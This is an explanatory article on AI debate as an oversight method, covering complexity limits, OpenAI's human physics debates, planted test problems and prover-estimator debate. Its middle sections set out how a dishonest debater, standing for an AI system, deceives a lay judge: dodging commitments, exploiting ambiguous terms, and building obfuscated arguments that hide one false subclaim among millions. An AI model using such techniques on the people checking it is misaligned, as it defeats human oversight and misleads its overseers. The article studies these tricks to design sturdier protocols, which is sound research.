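A small change in a question can decide whether short certificates are known. The junction labels prove that no route is shorter than 31 minutes. But suppose Alice claims that no route that passes each junction at most once takes longer than 400 minutes. No similar labels are known for this claim on a general road network. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that finding a shortest route is tractable, while deciding whether a route longer than a given length exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every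 problem in NP.

### Questions with proofs of both answers

If Alice must prove whichever answer she gives, a missing proof no longer counts as a "no". The debate can return "yes", "no" or "unproven". In 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved their main results for questions where this is possible, which they define using a time limit T and the judge O:

- A question belongs to NTIME^O(T) if there is a program that checks proofs of "yes" in at most T steps, with access to the judge. The answer is "yes" exactly when the program accepts some proof of length at most T.
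- A question belongs to coNTIME^O(T) if the same holds for proofs of "no".

Their results concern questions that are in both classes. Whether the supplier can cancel the contract before 2030 could be such a question. A proof of "yes" is a combination of clauses that lets the supplier cancel. A proof of "no" might be a clause stating that nothing in the agreement allows cancellation before 2030, together with an argument that this clause overrides the rest. The judge can assess either argument one step at a time. If the contract has no overriding clause, there may be no short proof of "no", even if the supplier cannot cancel.

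Alice has to find a proof, which can be hard even when the correct answer always has a short one. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has a prime factor ending in 3. If it does, that factor is the proof. If it doesn't, the proof is the two prime factors, which end in other digits, and a Pratt certificate for each. Either proof would take seconds to check, but nobody knows how to produce the one that exists.

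Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also require an honest Alice to have a solvable decomposition, one in which she can answer every subquestion that may come up. Her intervals for RSA-2048 don't qualify, because she cannot tell which contain a factor.

### How far the MA limit holds

Barnes and Christiano had earlier shown that debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power. NEXP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long. In 2020 they concluded that debate reaches only MA if the debaters are limited to polynomial time (P).

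A reader proposed that both debaters first write out their full arguments and then quote from each other's. Someone replied in the discussion that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, so it gives MA and not PSPACE.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that, for a question in MA relative to the judge, debate with a witness gives the right answer with polynomial-time debaters if an honest Alice starts with the witness. By the earlier argument, debate cannot go beyond MA, so MA is the exact limit under these assumptions.

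One of the assumptions is that only Alice may start with a certificate. The argument for the limit has a checker run Alice's strategy against Bob's honest program, which works only if Bob's program is known and needs no secret information. Changing who may have a certificate changes the limit:

| Who may start with a certificate | What polynomial-time debate can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | Questions a randomized computer can answer in polynomial time | Is RSA-2048 prime? |
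| Alice, if her answer is true | MA | Does this timetable problem have a solution? |
| Whichever debater is right | A class called S₂ᵖ, which contains all of NP and coNP | Does this timetable problem have no solution? |

All three rows allow the computers to consult the judge. In the first row, the checker can run both honest programs against each other and see who wins, so the debaters could have worked out the answer without a debate. Debate still lets a judge who can't do the computation confirm the answer.

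In the third row, if Alice says that no timetable works, Bob wins by showing one that does. If none exists, he has nothing to show and Alice wins. This is a valid debate with polynomial-time players, but nobody has shown that the question is in MA. So such debaters are not limited to MA in general, though they are if honest Bob has to work without a certificate.

The third row depends on the strong assumption that Bob has a working timetable whenever one exists, though. A real system would have to find it among 2^300 possibilities. If Bob finds nothing, people can conclude that there is no working timetable only if they have reason to believe he would have found one if it existed. They don't need to believe anything similar about Alice to accept a "yes" supported by a witness, because they can check the witness however she found it. Barnes and Christiano's limit is therefore a good guide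 to which conclusions people can trust without relying on a debater's ability to search.

Recursive debate doesn't get around this limit. If yes and no answers to a type of question both have checkable proofs, that type of question is already in NP relative to the judge, and so in MA. For these questions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a polynomial saving over writing out the whole argument.

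## Physics problems argued by people: long arguments with one hidden error

The same difficulty appeared when a team at OpenAI had people debate physics problems in plain English in 2019 and 2020. Their arguments looked ordinary, whereas a list of number intervals is an odd way to argue, and a judge might learn to distrust it on sight.

People who knew physics played the AI systems, and laypeople judged them. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a wrong one by any means. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, set the demanding target of judges picking the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

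Most of the questions came from L. C. Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*. They need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. In one of them, an iceberg floats in each of three bathtubs filled to the brim. The first iceberg contains an air bubble, the second a pocket of unfrozen water, and the third a railway spike. The reader must work out what happens to the water levels when the ice melts. Epstein's answer is that the first two stay the same and the third goes down. A forum user, neorich, in *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, accepted this for the second and third baths but argued that the first must go down too. The air in the bubble has weight, so it makes the iceberg displace a little more water, and when the ice melts that air floats away. The argument is hard to fault unless one remembers that the surrounding air also buoys up the iceberg, which cancels the weight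 of the air in the bubble if the air inside and outside has the same density.

Another question, which 15ongm quotes in full in *conservation of angular momentum energy question*, is about a streetcar that coasts without friction around a large circular track and then passes onto a smaller one. An answer sheet from the University of California, Santa Barbara, correctly gives the speed as unchanged. The rails push at right angles to the motion, so they can turn the car but not speed it up. The tempting wrong answer is that the car speeds up, like a skater pulling in her arms. A third question is about a ball on a string.

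### Choosing the judges

At first the judges were online workers who read an unstructured exchange of short statements, and many rushed through the task. The debates still failed when the judges were smart, motivated people who spent about an hour on each debate and could question the debaters.

Barnes and Christiano later accepted only judges who answered all five questions of a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition kept out people who might have solved the debate questions without help. By August 2020 the team felt ready for a harder test, and Barnes advertised in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for people "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side. The post also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. Judges had five minutes to decide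 the final round.

### What the rules had already fixed

The early debates failed mainly because the dishonest debater could avoid committing to a clear position. In one iceberg debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen with an uneven density. The opponent pretended not to understand and replied with a different question.

The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in total, and then objected to each other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection became the topic of the next round, and the judge ruled only on the last round.

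This led to new tricks, which the team answered with new rules. A dishonest debater could keep returning the debate to the same pointless question, so the team began deducting a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the error is recovers those points by winning. A dishonest debater could also make claims that were all true but misleading together, so the team also let debaters choose to argue about whether a round's claims supported the conclusion.

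Ambiguity was harder to deal with. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the bath overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air. The ice alone displaces more water after the air has gone, but that doesn't make the bath overflow. The debater could choose whichever meaning best answered each objection, and the honest side had trouble explaining this in 250 characters.

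The remedy was cross-examination. Barnes told the interviewer Filan in 2021 that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was unworkable because a debate could go in too many directions. Chelsea Voss suggested instead questioning a copy of the debater that hadn't seen the later debate. In an example adapted from Barnes and colleagues, Alice says there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between" includes 5, both of her counts are right but she has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second count is wrong. Bob asks a copy of Alice, made just after she wrote the claim, which meaning she intended. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob will attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If several copies give different answers, Bob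 can show the judge the contradiction.

Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised two substitutes. In the first, if a debater's answer surprised the opponent, both went back to where the disputed term first appeared, agreed on its meaning and replayed the debate from there. This required good faith, because a debater who was losing could keep going back. The second, which Barnes and colleagues hadn't tried when they described it, would use teams of two, with one member debating and the other out of the room. When a dispute arose, the challenged debater's partner would read the debate up to the disputed statement and answer the same question. The challengers would win if their own absent partner could tell which answer came from which person. A reader pointed out that a team that expected to lose could issue a challenge and guess, with an even chance of winning.

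The later rules also let debaters give probabilities, which Barnes and Christiano scored with a logarithmic rule. If the judge had preferred whichever figure turned out closer, a debater who said 99.99% would beat one who correctly said 98% in 98 cases out of 100. Under the logarithmic rule, the overconfident debater gains 0.02 points on the other in each of those 98 cases but loses 5.3 points in each of the remaining two, and scores worse on average.

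### An error that neither side could find

No rule fixed the next problem, which came up while Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt farther from one of two pipes than from the other. She was fairly sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But for the dishonest side she used Bernoulli's principle, under which pressure at a given height is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to give the two pipes different pressures, and therefore different distances. As the honest debater, she believed this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

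A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. But the team wanted each debate to be decided by one small claim that a layperson could assess, because comparing two large arguments gets harder as the subject becomes less familiar.

Barnes and Christiano then built such arguments deliberately, as trees of subquestions for the icebergs, the streetcar and the ball on a string. Near the top of each tree, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easier way to find it than checking every entry. One reader noticed that in the ball problem, the honest debater had spread doubt evenly over the subclaims, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

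The evidence that debaters can write long arguments with one hidden error is a few examples. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown this by experiment. They had written several such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone with practice could probably get good at writing them.

### How to hide one false claim among many

Barnes and Christiano also gave a construction in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a proposition A that, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50% chance of being true. She then asserts both A and A ⇒ F ("if A is true, then F is true"), which together imply F. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false when A is true and true when A is false, so exactly one of Alice's two claims is false.

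She then splits each claim again, using two more propositions, B and C, that are equally uncertain:

- A follows from B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.
- A ⇒ F follows from C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

Exactly one of these four subclaims is false, and which one depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| If A is | and | then the only false subclaim is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
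| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of one quarter.

Alice can repeat this as often as she likes. To split any claim X, she takes a new proposition P and asserts P ⇒ X and (P ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, both are true. If X is false, exactly one is false, depending on P. So after k levels there are 2^k subclaims and still only one is false. If someone checks m of them at random, without repeats, the chance of finding it is

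m / 2^k

For k = 20 there are 1,048,576 subclaims, and checking 1,000 of them at random gives about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. A 50% chance requires 524,288 checks. Alice only has to write out the two subclaims at each level the debate reaches, 40 in all. Each further level adds two subclaims for her to write and doubles the number of checks a random search needs.

The construction needs propositions whose truth Bob can't work out, and it leaves unclear how a judge could rule on the last subclaim if nobody knows whether B is true. A physics argument has to end in claims that a layperson can assess. Barnes and Christiano therefore give a looser recipe for ordinary language. Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and,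 if false, be substantial enough that assuming it would help her case.

Bob can attack the subclaim or the step from it to Alice's answer. If he attacks a true subclaim, she is now defending a true claim. If he attacks the step and the subclaim is false, she may still assume the subclaim is true, because under the rules debaters answer each question as if the earlier answers were right. After many rounds, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make a false claim easy to defend.

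### Why honest arguments look the same

Honest arguments for the same problems were also long and also depended on every step being right, so neither feature identifies the arguments with a hidden error. Barnes and Christiano's honest tree for the streetcar problem already had around 30 entries with less than half of it written out. Their honest tree for the iceberg problem had more than 20, and only one branch had reached a final claim. They thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one particular entry in the iceberg tree. The debater would have had to restructure that part to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy in air that neorich overlooked.

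The two sides also barely disagreed about any single claim. At the bottom of the streetcar tree, the largest disagreement was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest debater. Under the scoring rule, an honest answer of 99.9% has a better expected score than an opponent's 96% only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask of a layperson. Even if the judge is 99% certain of each claim, an argument that needs 30 independent claims to be true is only 74% certain.

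Asking whether an argument matches how the debater reached the answer doesn't help either. A physicist sees at once that the rails do no work on the streetcar. To convince someone who doesn't know what work means in physics, the physicist has to justify that shortcut or build a longer argument without it, and neither argument resembles the original reasoning.

### Small or robust

If Bob can't tell where an error is, he can do no better than choose at random. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can then trust two kinds of argument: those small enough that a random search would find a single error, and those robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many errors. The same 1,000 random checks give very different results:

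| Argument | Subclaims | Errors needed to make the conclusion wrong | Chance of finding an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,024 | 1 | 97.7% |
| Large and fragile | 1,048,576 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Large and robust | 1,048,576 | 1% of subclaims | over 99.99% |

"Small" is relative to the computation available in training, so a small argument could still be far too long for a person to read. Even so, Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. Debate could settle more questions if debaters could reliably find the errors in some class of larger arguments.

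Readers suggested ways around the problem, including writing out both arguments in full first. This works only if the arguments are short enough, but according to the reply, it is close to how debate would probably run in practice.

Another reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspicious in this way. The reply called this the obvious next step, but the honest debater may not be able to explain the suspicion. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will be messier than another, and debate is poorly suited to checking knowledge that comes from patterns in experience. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A lay judge is in that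 position in every debate, so a dishonest argument can succeed even if every expert finds it suspicious.

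## Inverting a hash function: exposing a debater who cannot solve its own subproblems

Bob may suspect that Alice doesn't know whether her subclaims are true, but the judge can't act on his suspicion alone. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (June 2024), Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving sketched a way for Bob to demonstrate that she doesn't know. Bob makes up a problem similar to Alice's, whose answer he secretly knows, and gives it to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy answers wrongly, Alice can't reliably solve problems of this kind, even though her argument requires that she can.

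Suppose Alice again claims that none of her intervals contains a factor of RSA-2048. Bob picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks the copy whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. He knows the answer because he chose the primes, but the copy would have to factor a 617-digit number. To take a small example, Bob multiplies 71 by 113 and asks whether 8,023 has a factor between 67 and 79. If the copy says no, Bob names 71 and the judge divides 8,023 by it to check.

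Complexity theorists call a problem that someone builds around a hidden solution a planted instance. The 2024 post calls it a trapdoor instance.

### The modified protocol

The proposal changes one step of recursive debate. Alice may still rely on her own heuristic and justify only the answers that Bob disputes.

1. Alice writes out her argument, including the answers she says her heuristic gave.
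2. Bob either names a step that he says is wrong or puts a planted problem to a fresh copy of Alice.
3. If the copy gives a definite answer, Bob may move the debate to the planted problem. If the copy says "don't know", he has to name a step in Alice's original argument.
4. Alice justifies the disputed answer one level down, and the process repeats until her justification uses only human judgement.
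5. Bob names one step of this last justification, and the judge checks it with at most one query.

Moving the debate helps Bob because he can always find the error in an argument about his own problem. He knows which interval holds the factor of his own product every time, whereas with RSA-2048 he would have to guess the right interval 309 times in a row.

If an honest Alice can solve this kind of problem, her copy answers correctly, so she wins if Bob moves the debate there. The "don't know" option protects her when Bob's problem is much harder than hers, such as factoring a product of two 10,000-digit primes.

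The protocol has two requirements:

- Bob can generate planted versions of the questions in Alice's argument, each with a witness that lets him answer it efficiently even though Alice's heuristic cannot.
- Alice cannot distinguish the planted questions from the ones that really come up in debates.

If Alice can recognize planted questions, her copy can answer "don't know" to those while she keeps bluffing about the real ones. Planted items are sometimes easy to recognize. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), an experiment on AI code review, added invented claims to a list that a language model had to score. The invented claims came last and had the labels SEED-A to SEED-D, which the model could read.

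### Two hash problems

A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output. Let h be a function of this kind that turns 2n bits into n bits. The post compares two problems, in which x, w and y are all strings of n bits:

- Proof of work: given a random x, find w such that h(x, w) = 0ⁿ, a string of n zeros.
- Inversion: given a random x and a random y, find w such that h(x, w) = y.

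Anyone can check a proposed w by computing h once, so both problems are in NP. For n = 256, finding w by trial and error would take about 10^77 attempts.

Bob can plant an inversion problem by choosing the solution first. He picks x and w at random, computes y = h(x, w) with one evaluation of h, and shows the copy only x and y. This works if h is a one-way function, which *Average-Case Complexity* defines as a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert at an output that came from a random input. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

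Every planted pair has at least one solution, while about 37% of random pairs have none if h behaves like a random function. But the copy cannot feasibly tell which kind of pair it has. Bob should still ask for w itself, because if he only asked whether a solution exists, the copy could say "yes" every time and be right about every planted pair.

He can't plant a proof-of-work problem this way, because the output has to be all zeros. If he picks x and w at random, h(x, w) will be all zeros about once in 10^77 attempts. Even if he can choose any x, finding a pair that works would mean finding an input that gives a chosen output, which the hash function is designed to prevent. Systems such as Bitcoin require only a certain number of leading zeros, so computers can find w with enough effort, but planting a problem still takes as much work as solving one.

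Now suppose Alice claims that no w gives all zeros for some x. She divides the possible strings into intervals and says none contains a solution. By the same estimate, about 63% of such claims are false, but Bob can't find w and can't make a similar problem to test her on. If he used an inversion problem instead, the copy would recognize it at once because y wouldn't be all zeros.

### Hiding a solution in a network or a timetable

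The post suggests that planting works when Bob can adjust part of the problem to fit a solution he has already chosen. In the inversion problem, he adjusts y.

In the planted clique problem, Bob hides a group of mutual friends in a network. If the network has a million users and each pair are friends with probability one half, the largest group of mutual friends would have fewer than 40 members before Bob changes anything. He then picks 100 users at random and makes them all friends with one another. Each gains about 50 friends, which doesn't stand out because the number of friends per user has a standard deviation of 500. If he did the same with 10,000 users, each would gain about 5,000 friends, and Alice could find the group by counting each user's friends.

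Bob can also plant a solution to k-SAT, the version of 3-SAT with k alternatives in each condition. He chooses an exam timetable, writes conditions at random and throws away any that his timetable breaks. This guarantees a solution but can reveal it. Three alternatives have eight combinations of true and false, and the timetable breaks the condition only when all three are false. Each alternative is true in four of the seven remaining combinations. So if 100 conditions mention whether exam A is on Monday, about 57 of them will agree with Bob's timetable, compared with 50 in a random list.

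With enough conditions, Alice could recover the timetable by majority vote. Bob can correct the imbalance by choosing more carefully which alternatives to negate, but he must also avoid subtler patterns.

All these problems have the form "given x and y, find w such that M(x, w) = y", where M is some program. Bob can always choose x and w and compute y. But the post gives no general way to choose them so that the result looks like a problem from a real debate.

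This is also hard to guarantee when people plant errors in ordinary arguments. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, tested AI judges by planting one defect in each of 120 clean answers. Sixty defects changed a single digit, and the other 60 were conceptual, misstating a rule, criterion or formula without changing any digits. The four judges labelled at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors. Planting gave the researchers a known error to look for in each answer, as it would give Bob, but invented defects may not resemble the mistakes that AI systems make by themselves.

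### Pairing every problem with its negation

Many questions ask whether any w makes a checking program M say "yes". Bob can't adjust the output here, because it has to be "yes". Brown-Cohen and Irving considered a restriction that would let him plant problems anyway. It requires each problem to come up about as often as its negation, in which a program ¬M says "yes" exactly when M says "no". More precisely, the probabilities may differ only by a polynomial factor:

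P[(x, M)] < poly(n) · P[(x, ¬M)]

Bob can then choose x, M and w however he likes. If M accepts w, he has a solution to the original problem, and if M rejects w, he has a solution to the negated one. He can discard some of the problems he makes so that each kind comes up as often as it does in real debates.

However, the negation of an easy problem can be intractable. If M accepts routes on a road network that have length at most k and pass each junction at most once, Alice only has to find the shortest route. But ¬M accepts routes longer than k, so she has to solve the NP-hard longest-path problem. Under the restriction, an honest Alice would face hard questions like this about as often as easy ones, so Brown-Cohen and Irving rejected it for debaters with limited computing power.

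### A copy that says "I don't know"

One reader asked why the copy couldn't answer "I don't know". Under the rules, Bob would then have to return to Alice's original argument, where he can't find the error. So Alice could give definite answers in her arguments and say "don't know" to any question asked without context.

The authors replied that they would need a link between the difficulty of related problems, so that repeated "don't know" answers to similar problems would count as evidence that Alice can't reliably answer the original one. They did not know how to formalize this similarity in a plausibly useful way.

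Suppose the copy answers "don't know" to 100 of Bob's products. If Alice claims she can factor any number of that size, this is strong evidence against her. But an honest Alice might know the factors of RSA-2048, perhaps because its makers told her, without knowing the factors of Bob's numbers. If the judge counts the 100 answers against her, she may lose even though her claim is true. If the judge ignores them, they can't expose an Alice who is bluffing.

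Bob could also mix questions from Alice's own argument with his planted ones. If the copy said "don't know" to one of Alice's questions, it would contradict her, and if it guessed the answer to a planted one, Bob could expose the guess. But this again works only if the copy cannot tell which questions Bob planted, and it could easily recognize RSA-2048 because the number is famous.

### When obfuscation is possible

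In the discussion of the post, Barnes suggested instead trying to show that obfuscated arguments are possible only in particular circumstances that people can identify. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many subclaims. This is easy with intervals of numbers, but Barnes thought that it might often be hard, and that people might be able to tell when it is. She proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing to see whether something makes it difficult.

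One case that worried Barnes was an AI system that justifies an answer by saying it learned the answer from many examples. For instance, it might have learned translation from texts in a single language. She thought that even then it might be hard to construct a lie that didn't soon contradict itself.

The reply was that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common. If the task is to find the best option, Alice may offer the best one she has found so far while knowing that more work would produce a better one. For example, she might offer a delivery plan that costs $1,000, and Bob, with twice as much computing power, might find one for $980. People can detect such cases by checking whether the answer changes when one debater gets more resources.

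Factoring is different because the gap between having nothing and having a factor is enormous, and doubling Bob's computing power hardly helps. The reply concluded that one would have to show such gaps occur only alongside extra structure that debaters can exploit. In factoring, that structure is the ease of multiplying primes, which lets Bob make test problems. Proof of work has an equally wide gap, but its structure doesn't let Bob build a problem around a solution he already knows.

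In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes thought it plausible that her own recipe for building obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. Irving wrote that experiments done since the original work had been too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped for more datasets designed to look for it.

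The authors' reply about "I don't know" also mentioned a different protocol with better properties. In that protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, Bob estimates how likely Alice's subclaims are to be true, so he doesn't need planted problems. A fresh copy of Alice still supplies the evidence for the judge's final decision. Research has since concentrated on this protocol. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites the 2024 post as earlier work. It includes the problem of how to bring counterarguments and cross-examination back into debate, but none of its ten problems about debate protocols concerns planted instances.

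## Do most studies show that a drug works? Arguments that survive small errors

Suppose 600 studies have tested a drug and 400 of them found that it works. Even if 99 of those 400 turned out to be worthless, most of the 600 studies would still support the drug. A few hidden errors therefore don't change the conclusion, whereas one false interval was enough to ruin Alice's argument about the factors of RSA-2048.

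Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, for arguments like the one about the drug. They corrected it in July 2026. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob no longer has to say which subclaim is false, and Alice earns points by showing that his probabilities for the subclaims are inaccurate.

### How far small errors can spread

Let z be the list of correct answers to Alice's q subclaims, and let M be the rule that combines the answers into a verdict on the main claim, such as a majority vote. Bob's beliefs are a probability distribution over all possible lists of answers z′. His marginal probability for a subclaim is the probability he gives to it being true, averaged over the possible answers to the others.

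The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every distribution that gives each subclaim a probability of at most ε of having the wrong answer,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ · ε

If ρ = 4, for example, and Bob is at most 5 percentage points off on every subclaim, he can be at most 20 points off on the conclusion unless he contradicts himself. The condition has to hold at every point the debate might reach when Alice splits claims in her usual way.

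For the drug, ρ is exactly 4. Bob can make the conclusion false by picking 100 of the 400 positive studies at random and calling them flawed, which leaves only 300 out of 600. He is then wrong about each positive study with probability 1/4 and wrong about the conclusion with probability 1, so ρ is at least 4. It is also at most 4. If each study has at most an ε chance of being flawed, the average number of flawed positive studies is at most 400ε. The majority disappears only when at least 100 of them are flawed, which happens with probability at most 400ε/100 = 4ε. Li and colleagues point out that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already used.

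The 2025 preprint measured Bob's errors differently, which made its main theorem wrong. It limited the errors in his conditional probabilities, meaning his probability for each study given his answers about the earlier ones. But Alice can challenge only his marginal probability for a study, and small marginal errors can hide larger conditional ones. Suppose Bob says there is a 40% chance that 100 of the positive studies, chosen at random, are flawed and a 60% chance that none is. Each study then has only a 10% chance of being flawed, yet he gives the false conclusion a 40% chance. If the studies were flawed independently, each with that 10% chance, the chance of 100 flawed studies would be less than one in 10^15.

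Bob's trick violates a 10% limit on conditional errors, because once one study turns out to be flawed, the chance that each of the others is flawed rises to about 25%. But nothing in the rules stops Bob from using the trick. The July 2026 version, whose authors include Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, limits the marginal errors instead.

The correction makes stability a stricter requirement. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving explained stability as meaning that if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. No argument can guarantee 95% under the new definition, because Bob might be wrong about all the subclaims at once in one case out of ten. The best possible guarantee is 90%, and for the drug it is 60%.

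### The debate round by round

At the start, Alice answers the question and Bob states his probability that the answer is "yes". A trusted random number generator then draws "yes" or "no" with Bob's probability, and Alice receives a small reward, 1/ρ^(d+1), if the draw matches her answer. Each round after that goes like this:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
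2. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The generator draws one combination from Bob's distribution, and the rule M turns it into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
4. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier estimate, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
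5. Alice picks a subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and Bob's marginal probability for it becomes the estimate in dispute.

The stake is 1/ρ^d for the first split and grows by a factor of ρ each round. After d splits the stake is 1, and the judge settles the last claim. As in cross-examination, the evidence comes from a fresh copy of Alice. The scoring is the same as before, except that the judge's verdict replaces the one drawn from Bob's probabilities.

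In a smaller review, five studies each tested a drug at five hospitals. A study counts as positive if at least three of its hospitals found a benefit, and the drug counts as effective if at least three studies are positive. Four studies are positive, each with a benefit at four hospitals, and the fifth found a benefit at only one. Two of the four positive studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ = 4/2 = 2, and the same calculation applies to the hospitals within each study. The initial reward is 1/8, and the stakes are 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

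Alice says that the drug is effective. If Bob agrees and gives correct probabilities throughout, she receives 1/8 at the start and nothing afterwards.

Now suppose Bob says the drug has a 0% chance of being effective. Alice gets nothing at the start and says his estimate is too low. If he then admits that four studies are positive, his own figures imply that the drug is effective, and she gets (1 − 0) × 1/4. To avoid this, he has to deny at least two of the four every time. His errors are least visible if he chooses the two at random, which gives each of the four a probability of 50%.

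Alice picks one of these studies and says that 50% is too low. If Bob gives the correct results for its hospitals, she gets (1 − 0.5) × 1/2 = 0.25. If he instead stays consistent with his 50%, he has to deny two of the four favorable hospitals half the time, so he gives each of the four a probability of 75%. Alice then picks one of those hospitals, the judge checks its results and confirms the benefit, and she gets (1 − 0.75) × 1 = 0.25.

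| When the truth comes out | Stake | Bob's error by then | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob admits that four studies are positive | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Bob admits that four of the hospitals found a benefit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The judge checks a hospital | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Whatever Bob does, lying costs him 1/4, twice as much as agreeing with Alice from the start.

The general proof follows the same pattern. Suppose Bob is off by E on a claim with stake s, and his largest error on its subclaims is e. By stability, his errors on the subclaims can account for an error of at most ρe on the claim, so Alice gets at least s(E − ρe). She then picks the subclaim where he is off by e. The stake there is ρs, so that error is worth ρse, the amount subtracted in the previous round. When we add up the rounds, the intermediate errors cancel, and Alice gets at least 1/ρ^d times Bob's initial error.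 Lying at the start saved him only 1/ρ^(d+1) times that error.

### The main theorem

Theorem 6.1 in the corrected paper concerns Alice's average payoff on questions drawn from some distribution. It has two halves:

- Completeness: suppose Alice has a solvable decomposition for all but a fraction γ of the questions, and her decomposition is ρ-stable for all but a fraction γ. Then she has a strategy that, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions, earns an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against every Bob, however much computing he can do.
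- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's and every η > 0, some Bob holds her average payoff to at most P[her answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η. This Bob is a circuit with O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) gates, where n is the length of the question, and every gate may call Alice's own strategy.

With ρ = 2 and d = 2, an honest Alice earns at least 0.125, while an Alice who answers 80% of the questions correctly earns at most 0.1 plus the margin η. Alice therefore earns more the more often she is right.

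An honest Alice needs a solvable decomposition because she has to know which of Bob's figures is furthest from the truth and in which direction. If she can't tell whether a study is positive, she can't tell whether 50% is too high or too low. UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists it as an open problem whether she could manage with less accurate knowledge of the probabilities.

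Alice needs stability because otherwise Bob can lie and divide his doubt among so many studies and hospitals that he loses little when the judge checks one. Suppose the drug counts as effective only if all five studies are positive, and a study counts as positive only if all five of its hospitals found a benefit. Every hospital did find one, but Bob says that the drug doesn't work and that one study is negative, though he can't say which. He therefore gives each study an 80% probability of being positive. In the next round he divides the remaining 20% among one study's five hospitals, which gives each hospital a 96% probability of having found a benefit. When the judge confirms a benefit at one hospital, Alice gets 0.04. An honest Bob would have lost 0.125, so Bob does better by denying a true claim. The organizers could set ρ to 5, which is the right value for this argument, but then an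 honest Alice gets only 1/125.

The soundness half assumes neither stability nor solvability, because it has to hold even when a dishonest Alice splits her claims however she likes.

### Bob's answer to a hidden error

Suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into five subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that the main claim is false and give each subclaim an 80% chance of being true, instead of guessing which one is false.

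Alice now has to choose a subclaim and say in which direction Bob is wrong. If she says that 80% is too low, she is right four times out of five and gains 0.2, the size of Bob's error. One time in five she picks the false subclaim and loses 0.8. On average she gains 4/5 × 0.2 − 1/5 × 0.8 = 0. Saying "too high" also gains her nothing on average.

If she happens to pick a true subclaim and hides the supposed error again, Bob spreads his 20% doubt over five more subclaims and is off by only 4% on each true one. With q subclaims at each level, his error is 1/q after one level and 1/q² after two.

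The factoring trick fails for the same reason. Nobody has to factor RSA-2048, because Bob uses the Miller–Rabin test to show that it isn't prime and gives each of Alice's ten intervals a 10% chance of containing the factor.

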